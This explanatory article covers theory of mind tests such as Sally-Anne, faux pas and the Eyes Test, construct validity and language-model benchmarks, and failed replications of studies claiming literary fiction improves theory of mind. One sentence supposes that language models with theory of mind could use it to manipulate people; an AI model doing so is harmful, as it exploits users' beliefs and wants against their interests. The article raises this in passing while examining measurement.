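# Do theory of mind tests measure theory of mind in language models? What the disputed studies of fiction and empathy show

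## Theory of mind, empathy and how they are tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists have tested it since the 1980s, often with short stories, and in recent years researchers have given the same stories to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the best-known story, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, another girl, Anne, moves it to a box. The researcher then asks where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

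The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explained that to reach it, a child has to consider both what Sally wants (the marble) and what she believes (that it is still in the basket). The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If the marble had not moved, a child could answer correctly by naming its real location, without thinking about Sally. Once Anne has moved it, a child who says "the box" has probably mistaken her own knowledge for Sally's. The examiner usually also checks that the child knows where the marble really is, since a child who lost track of the story would also answer incorrectly. According to *What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019), a review of tests used with psychiatric and neurological patients, children start to give the correct answer aloud at about age four. Some eye-movement studies found that children look longer at the correct place a year earlier.

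Psychologists call this a false-belief task. It became famous through *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), in which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave a puppet version to autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children. Autistic children's failures on the task might have meant only that the story was hard. In 1990, according to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, the psychologist Debbie Zaitchik devised a control. Sally takes a Polaroid of a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child says where the ball will be in the photograph. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's mind to answer correctly. A child who fails both tasks has some more general difficulty.

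### What the term covers

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a study of a chimpanzee. They said that a person or animal has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer stopped each tape before the end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to remove heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

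Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them, but they admitted that the experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah had solved similar problems in her own life, so she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done. They called this "empathy" and regarded it as a theory of mind limited to the other's purposes, with no inference about his knowledge. They proposed to test for it by changing the actor, because if Sarah's choices depended on who was in the cage, she could not simply be predicting her own behaviour. Critics of the tests on language models now raise much the same objection as the one about familiar sequences.

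Researchers have since come to use these terms inconsistently. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), Quesque, Apperly and colleagues brought together 45 specialists to agree on a lexicon. Ninety percent of them accepted "mentalizing" as the word for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and 66 percent already used it as a strict synonym of "theory of mind". The panel recommended reserving "theory of mind" for mentalizing that uses everyday psychological knowledge, such as the rule that mental states differ between people. Researchers who study language models mostly still use the two terms as synonyms.

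In ordinary speech, people also confuse theory of mind with several related concepts. Emotion recognition is naming the feeling that a face, voice or posture expresses. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling while knowing that it began with them. Sharing a feeling without that knowledge is emotional contagion, which Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, describes as a precursor of empathy, found in young children and many animals. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, whether or not one feels it too. It is hard to distinguish from theory of mind applied to feelings, and 85 percent of Quesque and colleagues' panel favoured calling it "mentalizing" instead.

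Each can occur without the others, though cognitive empathy always involves some theory of mind. Answering the Sally-Anne question takes only theory of mind, since it involves no face or feeling. A swindler who works out from a widow's letters that she is lonely has cognitive empathy, but he has read no facial expression and need not feel lonely himself. *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion* (Oakley, Brewer and colleagues, 2016) cites research on dementia in which patients could still recognise emotions but did badly at theory of mind. It also cites research on young adults with conduct disorder, who tend to score poorly at recognising emotions but about average on other tests of theory of mind.

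*Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010) offers the clearest comparison for affective empathy. Jones, Happé and colleagues tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others thought, but they cared about the victims of aggression as much as the comparison boys did. Boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about victims and reported less fear, but their scores on tasks about other people's thoughts did not differ significantly from the comparison group's. The boys rated their own concern on a four-point scale, and they may have misjudged or misreported what they would feel. The psychopathic group also had only 21 boys, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Two later meta-analyses, cited in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, did find deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy in psychopathic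 people, slightly larger for affective empathy. This weakens the popular view that psychopaths read minds perfectly but feel nothing. It does not undermine the distinction between the two kinds of empathy, since Singer reports that how strongly people empathise does not significantly correlate with how well they mentalize.

### The standard tests

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, cite a review of 220 theory of mind measures for young children, about three-quarters of which dealt only with beliefs. Besides the moved-object test, psychologists use a test with a misleading container. A bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, and the child has to say what someone who has never looked inside will think it contains.

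Higher-order tasks require reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks. In the story that Jones and colleagues used, a boy and a girl get some chocolate to share. While the girl is out of sight, the boy takes it from the fridge and hides it in his bag. A first-order question is where the girl thinks the chocolate is. As far as the listener knows, she thinks it is in the fridge. The listener then learns that the girl saw everything through the window and that the boy doesn't know she did. A second-order question is where the boy thinks she will look. The answer is still the fridge, and to give it the listener must represent his false belief about her belief. According to *Measuring Mindreading*, a review of tests for adults, children typically pass first-order tasks at four or five and second-order tasks at six or seven. People can follow longer chains of beliefs about beliefs,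 but with difficulty, and Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps.

To understand a faux pas story, a reader has to infer both a belief and a feeling. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one in which Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The examiner asks whether anyone said something they should not have said and what it was. After a question to check comprehension, the examiner asks whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. This last question matters most. The correct answer is no, and someone who answers yes has taken Lisa's mistake for a deliberate insult.

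The psychologist Francesca Happé wrote the Strange Stories for work on autism. Characters in the stories say things that are not literally true, as in jokes, lies, sarcasm and double bluff. In one story, a mother serves her daughter's favourite meal, gets no appreciation for it, and says how nice and polite that is. The person taking the test is asked whether what the mother said was true and why she said it. The second question matters more because the person has to explain the answer in their own words. Under a common scoring scheme, full marks require a correct explanation that mentions both thoughts and feelings.

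The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, uses photographs instead of stories. Test-takers see a photograph of a pair of eyes surrounded by four words, for instance "bored", "arrogant", "flustered" and "preoccupied", and pick the word that best fits what the person in the photograph is thinking or feeling. They don't have to say what that person believes or will do next, and researchers dispute whether the test measures theory of mind or emotion recognition.

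The Yoni task also uses faces, but they are cartoons. A face called Yoni appears in the middle of a screen, with a picture in each corner and an unfinished sentence above it, such as "Yoni is thinking of …" or "Yoni likes …". Yoni's gaze and expression show which picture completes the sentence. A second-order item might begin "Yoni is thinking of the chair that … wants", so the participant must also consider another face's gaze and expression. Comparison items such as "Yoni is close to …" require no thought about minds. Isernia, Rossetto and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization and normative data of the 48-item Yoni short version*, gave the task to 235 healthy Italian adults. Between 85 and 97 percent answered each first-order item correctly, compared with between 54 and 93 percent for each second-order item.

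| Test | Material | Usual length | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, first- and higher-order | Story, told aloud or in text; also puppets, drawings or video | Varies | Name a place or an object |
| Faux pas | Text | 10 stories with a faux pas, 10 without | Open questions |
| Strange Stories | Text | 24 stories, 6 controls about physical events | Explain a remark |
| Eyes Test | Photographs and words | 36 items | Choose one of four words |
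| Yoni task | Cartoons and a short sentence | 98 or 48 items | Choose one of four pictures |

A test's medium affects what its score reflects besides theory of mind. Reading comprehension and IQ influence results on the Strange Stories, as Eddy notes, whereas the Yoni task was designed to make few demands on language. A story's wording is probably among the least likely obstacles for a language model.

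### Stories and language models

A language model is a program that predicts text using a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers on huge quantities of writing from the web, books and other sources until the network is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings among other methods, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. No programmer has to write a rule about beliefs. The model writes by producing one fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. Story tests need almost no adaptation because the researcher can enter the story and question as text and the model answers in text. Strachan and colleagues gave people and models the same written items and marked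 both by the same rules, treating each of 15 separate chats with a model as one participant. Many current models also accept images, so picture tests are possible, but Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) consist of written scenarios.

The classic items have been in print for decades, so a model's training text may include them and their answers. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with the same logic but different content.

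Passing a test, even one with new items, does not establish that a model has theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and counts as recognising itself if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would not show that the test is worthless for children. Hu and colleagues conclude that people who argue over whether a model "has" theory of mind often mean different things. Some mean that its answers match human answers, and others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation as humans.

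Theory of mind tests were designed for humans, so the first question is whether they measure theory of mind in humans. Experiments on whether reading fiction improves theory of mind are a good case to study because their results failed to replicate and the tests themselves came under doubt. The second question is whether the tests measure theory of mind in language models, which learned from more stories than anyone could read in a lifetime. If models have theory of mind, or something that works like it, they could use it to manipulate people, since manipulating a person is easier with knowledge of what that person believes and wants. It may also help with alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, because a system has to work out an intention before it can act on it.

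## What makes a test a valid measure

Theory of mind, like intelligence or anxiety, is a construct, a quantity that psychologists can't observe directly and instead infer from test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended construct. When a child correctly says that Sally will look in the basket, psychologists need further evidence to conclude that the child used theory of mind to answer.

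A test can be reliable without being valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, so a reliable test ranks people in much the same order when they take it again. According to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), researchers often confuse the two, although reliability is only one requirement for validity. A tape measure gives very reliable figures for the length of people's hair, but those figures would be useless as a measure of intelligence.

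Face validity, which a test has if it looks as though it measures the construct, is weaker still. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described "empathy" tests that looked reasonable. A judge briefly observed someone and then predicted how that person would fill in a questionnaire, and researchers took accurate predictions as a sign of empathy. A mathematical analysis later showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he sees anybody. For instance, a judge who assumed that everyone answers as most people do could score well without noticing anything about the person he observed.

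A test can also predict an outcome without measuring any construct that its users care about. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer has applicants manipulate blocks. He has no interest in blocks, but he can use the scores if they predict how well people will do the job. Similarly, a company that only wants to know which chatbot will deal best with angry customers can check whether a theory of mind score predicts that. This check wouldn't show that the chatbot understands what customers feel, so the company would need other evidence to claim that it does.

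### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and they connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks whether the scores fit them.

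They illustrated this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relation.) X might measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety have the highest average score and psychopathic patients the lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result is conclusive, but a theory of anxiety, unlike a theory of ambition, predicts the whole pattern.

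A network can start out crude. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury columns somewhat because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. The columns then gave more regular results than touch, for example on melting points, and kinetic theory eventually explained why. By then, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks were vague by comparison. They also admitted that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate, researchers can't tell from that result whether the problem is the first test, the second test or their idea of the construct.

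In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick treated validity as a single concept that covers both what a score means and the social consequences of acting on it. Michael Kane, who refined this account, asked test users to write out and defend every step from a person's answers to the decision based on them. Suppose a clinic uses the Strange Stories to help diagnose autism, and a software company uses them to choose a chatbot. The clinic has to show that low scores don't simply reflect poor reading, while the company has to show that a chatbot that answers well about short stories also does well in long conversations with customers. Evidence for one use may give no support to the other, so on this account the Strange Stories can only be valid for a particular use.

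*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the third account, which is the hardest to satisfy. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations don't establish that causal link. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes. The Polaroid version of the Sally-Anne task comes close to this, because a child who passes it and fails the original probably has trouble with beliefs in particular.

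### Convergent and discriminant validity

Most validation studies rely on correlations between tests. A test has convergent validity if it correlates with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of different constructs. Suppose 200 adults take a vocabulary test and two theory of mind tests, one with written stories and one with cartoons. These invented figures show two possible results.

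| Pair of tests | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and cartoons | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Stories and vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Cartoons and vocabulary | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In result A, the two theory of mind tests agree fairly well although their materials differ, and neither correlates strongly with vocabulary, as we would expect if both measured theory of mind. In result B, the story test correlates more strongly with the vocabulary test than with the other theory of mind test, so if reading novels improved scores on it, the novels might only have taught vocabulary. The cartoon test is not clearly better. Its correlation with vocabulary is low, but its correlation of 0.30 with the story test is weak support for the idea that they measure the same thing. Two story tests would probably have correlated more strongly because both require reading, so agreement between tests in different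 formats is better evidence of validity.

Cronbach and Meehl also used correlations to estimate how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then perhaps at least 36 percent of that variation reflects creativity. The resulting estimate of 36 to 84 percent is wide, but it is more informative than calling the test "valid" or "invalid".

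Random error complicates all this because it makes correlations smaller. Two tests could measure exactly the same ability and still correlate weakly if people's scores on both were full of lucky guesses and slips. Psychologists correct for this with a formula:

r_true = r_observed / √(rel_x × rel_y)

Here r_observed is the correlation between tests x and y, rel_x and rel_y are their reliabilities, and r_true estimates what the correlation would be without random error. The formula treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they increase the spread of each set of scores but don't affect the covariance, the extent to which the two sets vary together. The standard deviation of the true scores is √rel times that of the observed scores. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard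 deviations, removing the errors means dividing r_observed by √rel_x and √rel_y.

Suppose the reliabilities in result B are 0.80 for the stories, 0.50 for the cartoons and 0.90 for vocabulary. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between stories and cartoons from 0.30 to 0.47, so noise accounted for some of the disagreement. But it also raises the correlation between stories and vocabulary from 0.60 to 0.71, so the story test still looks more like a vocabulary test.

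The formula assumes that errors on one test are unrelated to true scores and to errors on the other test, and that the reliabilities are right for the people in the study. If some participants were tired during both tests, for example, their errors go in the same direction and the corrected figure is too high. It is also too high if the researcher underestimates the reliabilities, and can even exceed 1. Reliabilities from another study may not apply, because they depend on who takes the test. Nearly all healthy adults answer the first-order Yoni items correctly, for instance, so careless slips probably account for much of the small difference between their scores. A "true" score is only free of random error, so the correction will not turn a story test that reliably measures vocabulary into a test of theory of mind.

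### One test, two populations

A test that is valid for one population may not be valid for another. Measurement invariance holds between two groups if people with the same level of the construct are equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they belong to. The Eyes Test could fail this requirement for people still learning English, since someone may read faces well without knowing the word "flustered". Researchers check for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to both groups and comparing how strongly each item depends on the construct and how hard the item is for people at the same level of it. If these differ between the groups, a gap in average scores may come from the test rather than from a real difference in the construct.

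The robot that passes the mirror test is an extreme case, and the test may still be valid for children. The philosopher Freiesleben (2026) gives a more realistic case in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A test that measures a skill in people may measure memory for the answers in a model whose training text contains the test items. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar problem with coaching. The test is still a valid measure of intellectual performance if coaching improves a pupil's performance at school as well as the test score, but its validity is poor if only the score improves.

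Researchers can't easily run the usual check between humans and a single model. Strachan and colleagues treated separate chats with one model as participants, which is convenient for comparing averages. But the chats differ only because the model's output is partly random, so they resemble one person taking the test repeatedly rather than many people of differing ability. Researchers need many different models to study how scores vary with ability.

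### A standard for language models

Freiesleben argues that researchers who test language models should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks the causal account asks for too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or theory of mind as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could conclude that benchmarks measure no capabilities in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

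Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's account gives little help in deciding what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben would have researchers draw up the network first, starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities so that the words keep their ordinary meaning. They would then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, combine these into scores for broader abilities, and check whether the scores of many models correlate as the network predicts. In humans, for example, reasoning correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Some studies have found models with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores, so either the benchmarks or the network must be wrong for models. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first. He also points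 out that researchers can give a model as many tests as they like, whereas psychologists find it hard to get the same people to sit dozens.

The best objection is Borsboom's, which Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so a fit with the network is at least necessary. If no such structure exists, he says, the fit still partly justifies describing models in psychological terms.

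This is a large concession, because many people who ask whether a model has theory of mind want to know what produces its answers, and different causes could produce the same correlations. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so two theory of mind benchmarks could correlate across models even if one measured reading comprehension and the other memory. Checks against other abilities might expose this, but they need a prediction of how strongly those abilities should correlate with theory of mind, and that prediction is based on humans. Researchers can revise the network to suit models, but Freiesleben accepts that this changes the meaning of the construct. "Theory of mind" in a model might then not be the ability that psychologists study in children.

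His proposal still seems a sensible minimum. If a benchmark's scores fit no plausible network, its validity is doubtful, and checking this takes little work. A benchmark that passes also needs the kind of evidence Borsboom asked for, such as experiments that change only what a character in a story can see.

### Current practice

Few benchmark developers meet even the minimum. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and the experts cut those to 445 by hand. One reviewer answered questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring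 and the paper's claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories.

About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered any evidence of construct validity. About 35 percent compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, the first step towards showing convergent validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while about 41 percent included artificial ones. Some theory of mind benchmarks use artificial tasks in which the model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what each speaker believes.

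The finer percentages should be read with some caution, because two reviewers who independently coded 46 of the papers agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also recorded whether authors gave evidence of validity, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has shown it. The sample did not include psychologists' journal studies, such as Strachan and colleagues'. But psychology has a similar problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack observes that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

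Kearns, who co-wrote the review, tried to do this for language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), a master's thesis posted online in February 2026. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the models' size (the number of adjustable values in the network). So size partly explains why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but much of the correlation remains.

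The standard tool for such data is factor analysis. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error specific to the task:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores, f its levels of the hidden abilities, L the table of weights (called loadings) and e the errors. Tasks that draw on the same ability should have high loadings on it (convergent validity), and other tasks should have lower ones (discriminant validity). When Kearns fitted an ordinary version of this equation with five abilities, one of them accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor in earlier results from the same public leaderboard and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, and built a version in which each ability depends partly on the logarithm of a model's size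 and scores follow an S-shaped curve from chance level to perfect. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest abilities accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. They loaded on recognisably different groups of tasks, such as simple counting or tracking objects as they change places.

Kearns's conclusion from this, that the general ability was an illusion created by size, is doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the split probably came mostly from the curve. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. Including size gave better results on measures that weigh accuracy against complexity, but worse results on measures of fit alone. When Kearns used the estimated abilities to predict scores on a task that had been left out, the average error was lower than with an existing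 method, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). The sample may also be less informative than the number of models suggests, because Kearns dropped only those with incomplete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones.

None of the 19 tasks was a standard theory of mind test, though one required models to detect sarcasm. To apply the method to theory of mind, researchers would have to test many models on several theory of mind benchmarks and on benchmarks of reading, memory and general reasoning. If the theory of mind scores correlated no more closely with one another than with the other scores, even after adjusting for model size, they would not be evidence that models have a separate theory of mind ability.

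## Experiments on whether reading fiction improves theory of mind

Someone who reads a novel spends hours working out what its characters believe, want and feel. If theory of mind improves with practice, reading fiction might improve it. In 2013 two psychologists reported that reading a single short text raised people's scores on the Eyes Test. Most attempts to repeat their result have failed, although averages over all the experiments show a small benefit from reading fiction.

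### Two claims about fiction

Psychologists have several reasons to expect that reading fiction improves theory of mind. One is that fiction simulates the social world, as Mar and Oatley argued in 2008. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (2024) that, on this view, a story simplifies social life and lets readers take a character's point of view from a distance, which should make social rules easier to grasp.

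David Kidd and Emanuele Castano argued more narrowly that literary fiction makes readers work out what characters are thinking, because the characters are complex and often act in ways that social conventions don't explain. They thought popular fiction depended more on plot and required less of this work. Schwerin, Lenhart and Richter (2025) suggest in *Short-Term Effects of Fiction on Social-Cognitive Skills* that style may also matter, because unusual language such as metaphor or irony could slow readers down and give them time to consider several interpretations of a character. They also admit that literary fiction is hard to define, which is a problem for every experiment that compares it with something else.

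These arguments support two different claims. One is that reading a story briefly makes people think more about other minds, so they do better on a test straight afterwards, an effect psychologists call priming. The other is that years of reading build a lasting skill. Priming could occur even if reading builds no lasting skill.

Researchers can test whether reading fiction has a short-term effect on theory of mind by randomly assigning people to read different texts. They can't randomly assign people to read novels for twenty years, so the evidence for a long-term effect consists almost entirely of correlations between how much people have read and how well they score on theory of mind tests.

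### Kidd and Castano's five experiments

*Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (Kidd and Castano, *Science*, 2013) reports five experiments in which people read a short text and then took one or more tests. The first experiment compared literary fiction with nonfiction, and the other four compared it with popular fiction. Experiments 2 and 5 also included people who read nothing. Participants in the last four experiments came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

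In the fifth and largest experiment, the literary stories were Alice Munro's "Corrie", Dagoberto Gilb's "Uncle Rock" and Alice Mattison's "The Vandercook". The popular ones were Dashiell Hammett's "Too Many Have Lived", Robert Heinlein's "Space Jockey" and Mary Roberts Rinehart's "Jane".

The table below compares literary fiction with the other texts in each experiment. The figures for Experiment 1 come from *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018). The F-values for the other experiments come from *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018), and the p-values follow from those F-values. An F-value compares the difference between groups with the variation within them.

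| Experiment | Comparison text | Tests | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonfiction | Eyes Test | 6.40 | 0.013 |
| 2 | Popular fiction | Photographs of whole faces | 3.71 | 0.058 |
| 3 | Popular fiction | Eyes Test, Yoni task | 4.07 | 0.048 |
| 4 | Popular fiction | Eyes Test, Yoni task | 4.39 | 0.040 |
| 5 | Popular fiction | Eyes Test, Yoni task | 6.20 | 0.014 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the texts had no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Participants who read the literary texts did better in every experiment, but no p-value is far below the threshold, and the one for Experiment 2 is slightly above it.

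If a treatment does nothing, p-values are spread evenly, so a significant result is as likely to fall between 0.025 and 0.05 as below 0.025. A real effect produces mostly very small p-values. Several p-values just under 0.05 therefore suggest that researchers tried several analyses and reported those that gave significant results.

Van Kuijk and colleagues applied this reasoning, known as p-curve analysis, to the four comparisons with popular fiction. The method ignores p-values above 0.05, which left three, two of them above 0.025. The three were spread more evenly than one would expect even from experiments with only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect (p = 0.027). They concluded that the experiments had little or no value as evidence. But the analysis used only three p-values and left out Experiment 1, so the p-curve is better treated as a reason to repeat the experiments,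 which they did.

They also doubted that one short story would make a measurable difference, because healthy adults practise theory of mind every day on the people around them.

### Direct replications

*Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero, Weisberg and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments by three independent research groups, which randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. The literary fiction group did not score significantly higher on the Eyes Test than any other group. Participants also took the Author Recognition Test, a checklist of real and invented author names that researchers use to estimate how much someone has read. As in 2013, people who recognised more authors scored higher on the Eyes Test, whichever group they were in.

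Samur, Tops and Koole (2018) thought the original samples were too small. Their paper, *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?*, reports four experiments with 1,006 people in total, using the same literary texts, test and kinds of participants as the original research. They preregistered one experiment as a direct replication, publishing their plan before collecting the data. Literary fiction had no effect in any of the four experiments.

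Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, taking the first suitable significant result in each paper. For Kidd and Castano's paper this was Experiment 1, in which 86 people read literary fiction or nonfiction. Kidd and Castano approved the plan in advance. The team tested 285 people, found no effect, and continued until they had tested 714, which gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. The correlation between reading literary fiction and Eyes Test scores was −0.027 (p = 0.47), compared with 0.269 in 2013. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.05, so any advantage over nonfiction in this design is probably less than a fifth of what Kidd and Castano reported.

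Other researchers had expected this failure. Camerer and colleagues had run a prediction market in which researchers bet on the outcomes. The final price for this experiment implied a 34 percent chance of success, compared with an average of 63 percent for all 21 experiments.

Kidd and Castano also published three preregistered replications of their own in 2019. In the first, as Schwerin and colleagues report, people who had already read a lot scored higher after literary fiction than after popular fiction, but people who had read little did not. The second and third experiments did not reproduce this result. On a moral judgement task, participants who read literary fiction made more moral judgements than the comparison group in the first experiment, about as many in the second and fewer in the third. Because the difference changed direction, it looks more like chance than a benefit of reading.

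### Who counts as having read the story

Kidd and Castano's main reply to their critics is that some participants didn't read the stories they were assigned. Someone who clicks through a story in a few seconds can't benefit from it, so keeping such people in the data could hide a real effect. In a 2017 commentary, they criticised Panero and colleagues for failing to exclude these non-readers and people who hadn't taken the Author Recognition Test, and argued that the random assignment had failed. According to van Kuijk and colleagues, when Kidd and Castano reanalysed the data with their own exclusion rules, readers of literary fiction scored significantly higher than readers of popular fiction.

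Panero and colleagues replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves …* (2017) that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results. Both sides could be right, because the original claim was that literary fiction improves scores more than popular fiction, nonfiction or reading nothing. An advantage over popular fiction alone would support only part of that claim.

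Kidd and Castano made a similar objection to the replication by Camerer and colleagues. They agreed that it followed Experiment 1 closely, but said their later experiments had better methods of removing people who hadn't read the text. Camerer and colleagues replied that it is usually better to analyse everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they did the reading. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but removing fast readers can make them less so. If one text bores people more than another, more of them will rush through it, and the rule will remove different numbers and perhaps different kinds of people from each group.

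In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition* (2022), Wimmer, Currie and colleagues gave people an excerpt from a novel, a memoir or a textbook, and excluded anyone who finished faster than a very fast reader plausibly could. This removed 19 percent of the novel group, 28 percent of the memoir group and 31 percent of the textbook group. If people who rush through the reading are also careless on the tests, excluding them probably raised the textbook group's average score more than the novel group's.

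Van Kuijk and colleagues' own replication of Experiment 5 is the most revealing case because they analysed the same data under two different rules. They recruited 558 people on Mechanical Turk and used the original six stories, divided into pages of about 1,200 words. Following Kidd and Castano, they removed people who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. They also removed people who didn't finish, took part twice or weren't native speakers of English, and a few with extreme scores.

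Of the 393 people left, those who had read literary fiction averaged 27.68 out of 36 on the Eyes Test, and those who had read popular fiction averaged 26.22, after adjustment for age, mood, reading history and several other factors. The 1.46-point advantage was significant (p = 0.001) and slightly larger than the 1.25 points in the original experiment. On the Yoni task, literary readers did better on items about what the cartoon face was thinking, but not significantly better on items about what it felt. Kidd and Castano had found an advantage on both kinds of item.

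Most of the same team had already analysed these data for a Dutch journal in 2015. They excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on any page, and the type of fiction had no significant effect on any of the tests. The two analyses also differed slightly in their other exclusions, but van Kuijk and colleagues consider the reading-time rule the most important difference.

The two rules can exclude different people. Suppose someone spends five minutes on the first page of a four-page story and two seconds on each of the others. The average is about 77 seconds a page, so the first rule keeps this person, who has skipped three-quarters of the story, while the second rule excludes them. Van Kuijk and colleagues suggest that the second rule is arguably better, since people who skip a page haven't followed the instruction to read the whole text.

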